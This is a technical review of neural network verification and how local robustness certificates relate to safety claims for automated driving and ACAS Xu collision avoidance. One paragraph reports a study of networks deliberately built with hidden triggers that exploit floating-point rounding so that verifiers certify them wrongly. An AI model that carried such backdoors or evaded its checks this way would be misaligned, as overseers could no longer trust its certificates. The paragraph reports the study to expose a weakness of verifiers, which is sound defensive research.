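# From local neural network certificates to safety claims about a whole driving domain

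## What a local certificate proves and what a claim about a driving domain needs

Formal verification of a neural network means proving by computation that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Most of these proofs concern image classifiers and cover tiny sets, each consisting of one example image and its nearly identical variants. Developers of automated vehicles rely on networks to read signs and traffic lights and to spot pedestrians, and their safety argument has to hold for all the roads, hours and weather in which the vehicle may drive itself. Researchers disagree on whether many small proofs can support a claim that wide, and on what else the argument would need.

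### A proof about one traffic sign

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) presents three neural networks for testing verification tools. Each network assigns a cropped photograph of a traffic sign to one of 43 classes. The networks have between 905,000 and about 1.8 million parameters and take colour images of 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels, or 2,700 to 12,288 input numbers. The best one labels 96.45% of German test images correctly. Each verification query specifies a test image x₀ and a radius ε, and the tool checks whether any image within ε of x₀ gets a different label.

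"Within ε" means that no single colour value differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε, though all of them may differ at once. The set of such images is the ε-ball around x₀ (geometrically a box, despite the name):

$$B_\varepsilon(x_0)=\{x : \max_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Write f(x)ⱼ for the score that the network gives to class j; its answer is the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

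$$\forall x\in B_\varepsilon(x_0):\ \arg\max_j f(x)_j=y_0$$

where y₀ is the network's own answer at x₀. Some papers, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) among them, use the true label of x₀ instead, which folds correctness into the definition. The choice matters. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point to a classifier that answers "dog" for every picture: it is perfectly robust and useless.

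In either version the question comes down to the sign of one number, the worst margin in the ball between the score of y₀ and the score of its closest rival:

$$m(x_0)=\min_{x\in B_\varepsilon(x_0)}\ \min_{j\ne y_0}\big(f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_j\big)$$

If m is positive, every image in the ball keeps its label. If it is negative, at least one does not.

A verifier can return three verdicts. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the region, and the proof is a certificate for that region. "Refuted" means that the verifier found a counterexample, an image in the region that the network labels differently. "Undecided" means that time ran out or the method was too coarse, and it is not evidence for or against the property. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a proof is much harder to check from outside. In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition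 for these tools, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided query earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses 150 points (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The 2025 programme included 45 queries on the traffic-sign networks, covering three images per network at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved none of them, refuted 43 and left two undecided. Nine of the queries use the smallest radius, so it must have refuted at least seven of those, meaning that changing each colour value by at most one step was enough to alter the label. Postovan and Erașcu had chosen the networks for accuracy and small size, and other networks do much better. Still, developers have to train for the clean case of a sign with a proof around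 it.

Researchers usually summarize the verdicts over a test set as certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves locally robust at that radius. This is a lower bound on the share that is robust, because undecided inputs count as failures. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) shows how loose the bound can be. On one network for handwritten digits, a verifier that needs little computation certified 14% of the images, and one that needs more certified 22%. Running the second verifier only on the images where the first had failed raised the figure to 36%, against a ceiling of 48%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time budget as well as on the network.

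### How a verifier reaches its verdict

Bound propagation starts from the box of allowed pixel values and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Most networks contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The verifier encloses each unit between simple limits, often straight lines, and loses some precision every time. If the lower limit on m is positive, the certificate is complete. If not, the network may fail on some allowed input, or the limits may be too loose. Exact solvers avoid this imprecision by translating the network into constraints with a yes-or-no choice for each ReLU unit whose input can change sign within the box. The problem is NP-hard, and the number of combinations can double with each such unit. Branch and bound combines the two approaches by splitting the problem into smaller ones where the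 limits are too loose and bounding each separately.

As a toy example of splitting, let the margin be 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. Interval bounds treat the two ReLU terms as independent, so they allow both to equal 1 at once and give a lower bound of −0.5, which is inconclusive. If we split the interval at zero, one of the two terms is zero in each half. The lower bound then rises to 0.5 in both halves, which proves the property.

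According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools of 2025 seem to converge on bound propagation inside branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 25 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
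| Larger photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

These counts are not certified accuracies. The proposers of both photograph benchmarks and the transformer benchmark had removed queries that a basic method could already prove, and most transformer queries with known counterexamples were also removed. The time limit for these benchmarks was about 100 seconds per query. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool also proved 17 of 18 queries on a network with 138 million parameters, but those queries ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The Collins Aerospace network is the only one in the table with an input as large as a modest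 camera frame (a 640 by 640 colour image has 1.2 million values), and it yielded no proofs. The figures date from July 2025, and VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026.

A certificate also inherits the faults of the program that issued it. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 queries in which the designers had hidden a counterexample, so that any "proved" verdict probably indicated a bug. NeuralSAT, second overall, returned 12 such verdicts and another tool, CORA, 18. (α,β-CROWN refuted all 50, though its own team had proposed the benchmark.)

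Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers reason about the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers in an order that depends on hardware and software. They deliberately built networks with hidden triggers that respond to these features of the computing environment, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. The function in the proof also differs from the program in the car for networks without such triggers.

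### What a claim about the domain looks like

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving function is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speeds, in which it is designed to work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a list of parameters with their ranges and the relations between them, such as how a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. Driving at night in the rain, for example, limits the time of day to between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and the precipitation to above zero. The paper adds that any ODD is an approximation, since engineers can hardly write down in advance relations that depend on something like weather.

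A classifier, however, receives pixels, and one point in the ODD, say 50 km/h at dusk in light rain, corresponds to an enormous number of possible images. A claim about the domain is therefore a claim about the set X of all images the camera can deliver within the ODD, and nobody has an exact description of that set. A local certificate covers a box of pixel values, which is not how an ODD specification describes driving conditions.

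Some images in X are also far more common than others. The operational profile, written Op(x), is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. With it, Dong and colleagues define the failure probability per input:

$$\lambda=\int_{X} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here I(x) is 1 if the network errs on x and 0 otherwise. They call λ the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. It is the long-run share of errors over independent draws from the profile. Consecutive frames from a moving car are far from independent, so λ does not translate directly into failures per hour. Errors also differ in how much they matter. Dong and colleagues distinguish labelling a red traffic light green from the reverse mistake, which reduces performance but is not safety-critical.

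A claim about the domain can now take two forms. The universal form is that no input in the domain fails:

$$\forall x\in X:\ I(x)=0$$

The probabilistic form is that an input drawn from use fails with probability at most p, with confidence 1 − δ:

$$\lambda\le p\quad\text{with confidence }1-\delta$$

The confidence applies to the method that produces p, which must give a true limit in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated samples. The universal claim implies λ = 0 for every operational profile on X. The probabilistic claim allows some failures and holds for only one profile, so p may no longer be valid if the same car moves to a city with different signs or more snow.

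Claims about a whole driving domain matter to vehicle makers because of ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situations it encounters on the road. The standard calls for acceptance criteria, which a manufacturer uses to judge whether the remaining risk of a hazard is acceptable.

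### The missing premise

Suppose a verifier has issued n certificates around n test images, and suppose that the certified answer is also the right one in each region. These are n true statements about n regions. They imply nothing about any point outside. To see this, imagine two classifiers that agree, and are right, on all n regions. One is right everywhere else as well, the other wrong everywhere else. Both have exactly the same certificates, so the certificates cannot tell them apart. If U is the union of the regions and Op(U) the probability that the next input falls inside it, all that follows is

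$$0\le\lambda\le 1-\mathrm{Op}(U)$$

When U is a minute part of what the camera sees, the upper limit is close to 1 and of no use.

Test images lie far apart compared with the typical radius of a certificate. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the distance from every test image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to its nearest neighbour in the test set. The closest pair was 0.33 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and most pairs were much further apart. At any radius below 0.33, no test image lies in the ball around another, so certifying every test image but one would not cover the remaining one. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen concede that results on a test set guarantee nothing for unseen balls, but they defend testing this way as a means of comparing the robustness of networks.

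An argument from the n statements to either form of claim needs another premise. It could be full coverage, meaning that the certified regions together contain every input in X. It could be a known distribution, which gives each region its weight and lets us calculate a number from the inequality above. A third option is smoothness. If the network's scores cannot change faster than some known rate, a comfortable margin inside a region extends the guarantee a calculable distance beyond its edge. Global robustness, a requirement on all inputs in the domain, is a related idea. The last option is random sampling, which assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the operational profile, so that the share of failures among them limits λ. This premise is about how the points were chosen and does not require a proof around any of them.

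Work on the problem divides into four views, according to the premise they rely on.

Researchers who want to prove a property over the whole domain describe the domain with a few parameters and verify it piece by piece until they have covered all of it. The competition already includes small control tasks of this kind, where the property must hold over an entire bounded state space of two to six dimensions.

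A different approach weights proved regions by how often they occur. It divides the input space into cells, uses robustness evidence to estimate how likely the network is to fail in each, and adds up these estimates, weighted by the operational profile.

Sampling estimates the failure rate λ by counting errors on inputs drawn as they would occur in use and computing a limit on λ from that count. This does not require certificates, though they may serve as supporting evidence.

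The remaining view is that certificates are useful for comparing networks, finding weak spots and ruling out small adversarial changes, but that the risk figure for the safety argument must come entirely from other sources.

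## Proving a small input domain in full

If the certified regions cover the entire domain and the certified answers are right, it no longer matters what the operational profile is, such as how often it rains or how often another car cuts in. Camera images have far too many pixels for such a proof. But some networks take only a handful of numbers, each with a known minimum and maximum, and a verifier can check their whole domain in a finite number of steps.

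### Cutting the domain into boxes

The procedure applies branch and bound to a whole domain instead of a ball around one image. It needs the domain D, given as one range per input variable, and a specification of the allowed outputs for every input in D.

1. Put D on a list as a single box.
2. Take a box off the list and compute limits on the network's outputs over it, by bound propagation or with an exact solver.
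3. If the specification allows every output within those limits, record the box as proved and return to step 2.
4. If not, run the network on a few inputs from the box, such as its centre and corners. A forbidden output is a counterexample and refutes the specification.
5. If no counterexample turns up, halve the box along one input and put both halves back on the list.
6. If a box reaches a chosen minimum width and is still undecided, mark it and leave its inputs to a fallback that does not use the network. Stop when the list is empty.

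Neighbouring boxes share their faces, so no input falls between them. A designer who has a fallback can also mark the boxes that contain counterexamples, continue verifying the rest, and use the network only outside the marked boxes.

Suppose the limits over a box of width w are off by at most Cw, where C depends on the network, and the network meets the specification everywhere with a margin of at least m. Every box narrower than m/C then passes. With d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the number of boxes needed is at worst of the order of (C/m)^d. But the margin drops to zero wherever the network switches from one answer to another. If the specification demands a single answer on each side of that surface, the boxes that straddle it never pass, however small they are. A proof therefore needs either a tolerance or a fallback near the switch.

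The exponent d determines whether this is feasible. Covering the unit cube with boxes 0.1 wide takes 1,000 boxes in three dimensions, 100,000 in five and 10 billion in ten. At one millisecond per box, checking them all takes one second, under two minutes and about 116 days. Halving the width multiplies these counts by 8, 32 and 1,024. For the smallest traffic-sign images, which have 2,700 input numbers, the count at width 0.1 would be 1 followed by 2,700 zeros. Splitting boxes only where necessary greatly reduces the count in practice, because large boxes suffice where the answer never changes, but the worst case is still exponential in d.

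### Ten properties of an aircraft system

The best-studied networks of this size were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers computed the advisories offline and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds). Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used.

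*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an exact solver and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Of the property-network pairs it checked, the solver proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The first property alone took about 110 hours of computation. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the original checks took from seconds to days, and the competition allowed 116 seconds for each. By 2025, α,β-CROWN could decide all of them.

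Thirty-five of the 36 counterexamples concerned a single property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

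Proving every property would still have fallen well short of verifying the whole domain. The ninth property, for instance, applies only to distances between 2,000 and 7,000 feet, a narrow band of angles, and low speeds. That is about 0.000003% of the five-dimensional volume of the operating range the networks were trained for. Other properties cover more, but together they are sensible requirements that do not determine the right advisory for every input.

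### The table as specification

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) used the ACAS-Xu lookup table, which is part of the industry standard, as the specification. They aimed to guarantee that any departure of a network from the table would be detected.

The designers cut the input space along the table's own grid lines, so that every box has table entries at its corners and none inside. A box passes if each advisory that the network can give anywhere in the box is also the table's advisory at one of the corners. This provides the tolerance that splitting needs, because where the corners disagree, the network may switch between their advisories anywhere in the box. DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier, checked the boxes quickly, and two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, handled those it left open. For every box without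 a proof of agreement, the designers kept the corresponding table entries on board as a "safety net". In flight, a small module checks whether the current input lies in one of these boxes. If so, the table supplies the advisory, and otherwise the network does.

Covering all five inputs would have required about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues instead assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network and the exact solvers another 48 to 63 hours. At that rate, the full set would take the same machine centuries. They fixed the speeds on the grounds that these represent the worst case "most of the time", with slower aircraft leading to similar decisions. That is a plausible engineering judgement, but the proof does not establish it, so the guarantee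 covers only aircraft at the same altitude flying at those two speeds.

The two selected networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The fallback covers every known error, so an error rate of roughly 5%, which would otherwise be alarming in a collision-avoidance system, affects only how much of the table has to stay on board. That was 162 kB for one network and 39 kB for the other, compared with roughly 122 and 218 MB for the networks themselves.

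### Checking points instead of boxes

Enumeration takes less computation. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) puts a rounding step in front of the network, which replaces each input with the nearest point on a fixed grid. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can run it on all of them. The grid for one ACAS Xu network had 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four for each of two speeds, 860,672 points in total. Running a larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds. A conventional verifier needed 171 seconds on the same network for the ninth property alone, which covers a region containing 60 grid points.

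The result is also exact in a way that verifiers rarely achieve. If the enumeration runs on the hardware and software used in flight, it executes the deployed program itself, so the rounding differences that Szász and colleagues exploited no longer matter. The rounding step slowed the network down by about 2%.

Checking every grid point covers the whole domain only if the system rounds its inputs to the grid. Without rounding, a network can be right at two neighbouring grid points and wrong halfway between them, an error that a box proof would rule out but enumeration would miss. With rounding, every real input becomes one of the checked points, but the system treats all inputs that round to the same point alike. Forty-one evenly spaced angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 56,000 feet, the greatest distance on the grid, that is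 about 4,400 feet sideways. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry still avoided collisions effectively.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the hybrid design, which combines enumeration with a safety net. The team, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS consists of 40 networks with three inputs each, and VCAS of nine networks with four inputs each. They compared 120 combinations of activation function, depth, width and output format, and trained each network five times per combination. They trained on the complete table and held nothing back for testing, because the aim is to compress a known finite function and overfitting does no harm. After training, they ran each network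 on every grid point and stored every wrong answer in a lookup table, which the system consults before the network.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
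| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | about 77 hours | about 269 hours |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point. At run time it maps each input to the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the original systems, which interpolate between table entries, and from the box proofs. They leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work.

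The comparison with ACAS X overstates the memory savings. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS has only about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million, and a table would need to store only an advisory for each. A plain array with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the hybrids. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact storage format would bring the VCAS hybrid down to 20 MiB, smaller than the array, but the HCAS hybrid would still be larger than its array. The networks could save memory on the real systems, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that a single partition of the turn logic has about 1.2 billion states, but they warn against using their current network sizes to predict sizes at that scale.

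The table can also be compressed without a network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) encode the table as a graph of yes-or-no decisions that reproduces it exactly, and they check safety properties directly on the graph. When the specification is a finite table, a network adds nothing to correctness, so it is worth using only if it saves memory or runs faster.

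Testing every point on the input grid is attractive for certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants developers to quantify how well a trained network generalizes beyond its data, and statistical bounds for large networks are usually too loose to help. A complete sweep leaves no untested points on the grid to generalize to. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops similar assurance arguments for ACAS Xu, based on a standard that was still a draft.

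### Correct at every step and still unsafe

Neither the ten properties nor agreement with a table directly expresses the system's purpose, which is to prevent collisions. Each advisory changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the network's next input, so a collision results from a sequence of decisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the network and aircraft together as a closed loop. It assumes favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

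Their method divides all collision states, those in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, into small pieces. It then works backward, second by second, to compute which earlier states could have led there given the network's advisories. As in the enumeration above, the network receives rounded states. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are still beyond the system's range, there is a path to a collision; otherwise, the rounded system is safe.

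On the full operating range, the search found a path to a collision within a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding. In one encounter, the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) is already moving clear of an intruder behind it, and the network turns it back into the intruder's path. The proof succeeded only for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks again led to a collision. The analysis covers only the networks, so it does not show whether the table they imitate has the same fault.

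The best argument for covering the whole domain is that random testing can miss collisions. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were changing their vertical separation. They found an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. None involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, so someone who had run only the simulations would have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

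The computation required depends heavily on how one divides the domain. An earlier proof for a simplified turn system, with both speeds fixed, needed 74 million partitions and 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved larger networks safe at the same fixed speeds in about a minute by rounding the states and working backwards from the collisions.

### A classifier that listens to tyres

Car makers also use learned functions with fairly simple inputs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem et al., 2021) describes one from a project between Porsche and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, a classifier decides whether the road is dry, and the chassis control adapts to the available grip. The safety requirement was that the classifier must not report "dry" on a road that is not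 dry. It was rated ASIL B, the second lowest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262, the standard on failures of vehicle electronics.

During training, the classifier, which is not a neural network, builds a typical sound pattern, or prototype, for each class. In operation, it adjusts the "dry" prototype to the circumstances with a polynomial and measures how far the current sound lies from it. If the distance is below a threshold, the answer is "dry"; otherwise it is "not dry". Engineers can inspect the prototypes, and small changes in the sound cannot produce large jumps in the result. The project made no formal proof over a domain, but Burton and colleagues used this continuity to argue that they needed fewer road tests, since a tyre with medium tread depth should behave somewhere between a new one and a worn one.

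Burton and colleagues tried to list the domain by breaking it down into properties of the tyre, the road surface and the air that carries the sound, then combining all feasible values. Even for this modest function, the list was too long to test, so experts shortened it, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyre sizes. The safety case is based on this list, the choice of algorithm, the training data and the tests, with field tests to confirm the assumptions. The argument is largely qualitative, and Burton and colleagues concede that the statistical performance the classifier should have to show is still an open question.

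Part of the chain could conceivably have been proved in full. The sound features that lead to "dry" form a ball around the adjusted prototype, so the set can be described exactly. But no document specifies which sounds a dry road makes, so there is nothing to compare the ball with. Like ACAS Xu, the function has a fallback, since "not dry" only makes the control more cautious than necessary, but it has no reference table like the one for ACAS Xu.

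### Which driving functions qualify

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial applications of machine learning. He writes the ideal safety requirement as a universal claim over the inputs that meet certain assumptions, but argues that for realistic systems one has to infer this claim from evidence. ACAS Xu avoids the problem of specifying every output because its specification came before the network, which is only a smaller copy of it.

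In a car, the closest equivalents are networks that replace an existing table or formula, such as the calibration maps in engine control. Some driving functions could also be checked in full. A controller that keeps its distance from the car ahead might use only the gap and the two speeds, and a stopping-distance formula could determine when it has to brake. With gaps up to 200 metres, speeds up to 60 metres per second and boxes one unit wide in each dimension, the domain has 720,000 boxes, a little more than twice as many as Damour and colleagues checked. One would still have to examine how the controller and the cars behave together in a closed loop, as the collisions in ACAS Xu show.

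Such a proof starts from the measured gap. If the gap comes from a camera, a second network has to estimate it from an image, and the system no longer has just a few bounded inputs unless a few parameters, such as fog density, can describe the images.

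## Proving steering over ranges of fog, night and low sun

Fog or dusk changes all the pixels of a camera image together, so a few quantities may be enough to describe the change. Suppose a function g turns such quantities, collected in a short list θ, into an image. We can then place g in front of the network f and verify the combination, which has only as many inputs as θ has entries. Splitting the input range becomes affordable again, and the result is a statement of the form

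$$\forall\theta\in\Theta:\ f(g(\theta))\in S$$

where Θ is the range of conditions and S the set of safe outputs. The proof covers every image that g can produce. To carry it over to the road, we need the premise that the real camera images are among them, or close enough for the network to respond in the same way.

### One dial per camera position

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) took this approach to steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their networks map a camera image directly to a steering command, while a separate controller holds the car at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph). They trained two networks for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. On each road, one network (clear-trained) learned only from clear conditions, and the other (mixed-trained) learned from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

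Large teacher networks of about 107,000 ReLU units first learned to imitate a conventional path-following algorithm. Because verification takes more computation as networks grow, smaller student networks then learned to imitate the teachers, and the verifier was run only on the students. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units and the arterial students have 50,944 and 101,888, so the largest student is almost as big as its teacher.

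For each camera pose p (a position and a viewing direction), Ghalan and colleagues rendered the scene once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They joined the two images by a straight line:

$$x_p(s)=x_p^{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}}-x_p^{\text{clear}}\big),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the condition at full strength at s = 1. In between, each pixel is a weighted average of its values in those two images. A highway network takes 84 by 28 colour pixels, or 7,056 numbers, but here they all depend on a single unknown, s.

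The two images must show exactly the same view, which is why the study needed a simulator. ACDC, a dataset of real photographs, pairs views in bad conditions with clear views of the same places, but the photographs come from separate drives, so they also differ in viewpoint and scene content.

The verification used CROWN, a form of bound propagation, and split the range of s into 16 pieces at every pose. With only four pieces, the bound for one case had been 7% above the permitted limit.

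### From lane width to steering tolerance

A car 2.164 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.668 metres to spare on either side. Ghalan and colleagues converted this lane budget into a limit on steering. A constant steering error Δδ turns the car away from its lane at a rate of vΔδ/L, where v is the speed and L the wheelbase, 3.005 metres. The heading error grows in proportion to time, and the sideways offset with the square of time:

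$$y(T)=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

T is how long the error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. If T is 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance in their units is 0.0120.

The quantity they compare with this tolerance is an average over the lap. Let Δₚ(s) be the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and its steering on the clear image at the same pose. A policy passes if

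$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_P\in[0,1]}\ \Big|\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\Big|\le 0.0120$$

so the strength may differ from pose to pose. They had started by testing the single worst frame, but that rejected policies that drove cleanly. Their argument for averaging is that a brief spike washes out of the car's path, whereas a lasting bias pushes it out of the lane.

### Proofs and laps compared

Each policy also drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre in those laps, followed by the verdict on the proof.

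| Policy | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

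The proofs for clear conditions are trivial because the deviation from the clear image is zero by construction. In ten of the other twelve cases, the proof and the laps agreed, with five policies passing both and five failing both. In the remaining two, the proof failed but the car stayed in its lane, so the proof erred on the side of caution. No policy with a proof left its lane, but five proofs is a small sample.

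The highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at the steering bias at which highway laps began to leave the lane. The fit therefore partly accounts for the agreement on the highway. They reused the value unchanged on the arterial, so the arterial is the real test, and the agreement there is four out of six.

They add that the verdicts do not depend on the exact value of T, but they support this only with the highway results, where every verdict stays the same across a 1.7-fold range of T. The arterial results are more sensitive. They cite 1.5 seconds, roughly the human reaction time to surprise events, as lying within that range. Using that value raises the tolerance by half, because the tolerance varies with 1/T². Both refusals of the mixed-trained arterial policy rest on patterns of strengths that push the average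 to about 1.2 times the tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, those patterns would reach only about 0.8 times the tolerance, and the policy might pass.

Ghalan and colleagues found actual strengths, varying from pose to pose, that produce the excess, so these refusals are not a result of loose bounds. CARLA renders fog uniformly along the road, so no lap could have included such a pattern. Real fog is patchy, but a real road is unlikely to have exactly the patches that push the steering the same way at every pose.

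The mixed-trained arterial policy has a proof for low sun, yet it came within a rounding error of the lane budget. One likely reason is that the tolerance was set as if the disturbance could use the entire 0.668 metres, although the policy strays 0.40 metres even in clear conditions. If the two errors can add up at the same place, only 0.27 metres are left for the disturbance, and the tolerance should be about 0.005.

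The arterial was harder for other networks too. Sixteen more mixed-trained students drove 83 laps under a stricter standard, and none met it. Ghalan and colleagues ruled out network size and image resolution as causes and attributed the difference to the road. Its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. Two roads are too few to tell which feature of the road matters.

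### The worst case between the renders

The study's title refers to two arterial cases. The clear-trained policy had an average bias of 0.69 times the tolerance at full fog and 0.37 times at full low sun, so both cases would have passed a check of only these endpoints. But the bias peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at s = 0.41 for fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 for low sun. The policy left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

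The worst case at s = 0.41 cannot explain why the cars left the lane, because they drove their laps at s = 1, in full fog and full low sun. They left the lane even though the average bias at that strength was within the tolerance. Nobody has yet driven at the intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work.

The two cases are better evidence of a fault in the criterion. Both policies would have counted as safe if the averaged bias had been checked for the exact condition in which the car drove. The clear-trained highway policy in low sun appears to be a third example, because it left the lane even though its average goes outside the tolerance only when the strength varies along the road. All three refusals were correct, but the successful proofs rely on the same average. If a car can leave its lane with an average bias of 0.37 times the tolerance, a bound below 1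 times the tolerance does not prove that it will stay in its lane.

The proof and the laps clearly agree in only one arterial case, the clear-trained policy at night, where the bound is thirteen times the tolerance.

### What 133 poses cover

An average over a lap can hide a dangerous stretch of road. The arterial proofs use 133 poses, one for every eighth steering command. If the disturbance causes a bias of ten times the tolerance at 13 consecutive poses and none elsewhere, the average is 0.98 times the tolerance and the policy passes. But by the formula for the sideways offset, a bias that large uses up the lane budget in 0.6 seconds, and here it lasts about 20 seconds. A long drift to the left in one part of the lap can also cancel a drift to the right in another when the two are averaged.

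The tolerance comes from an error lasting 1.85 seconds, so an average over 1.85 seconds would fit it better. But the poses are 1.6 seconds apart, so that window would contain only one or two of them. The result would be close to the single-frame test, which Ghalan and colleagues discarded because it rejected good drivers. Neither statistic yet seems to separate safe from unsafe steering reliably.

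Consecutive poses are about 14 metres apart, and the network outputs seven more commands between them. The proofs do not cover the images used for those commands, or images taken when the car is half a metre off its usual line. If the bias changes slowly along the road, the 133 poses may give a good estimate of the lap average, but that inference relies on sampling.

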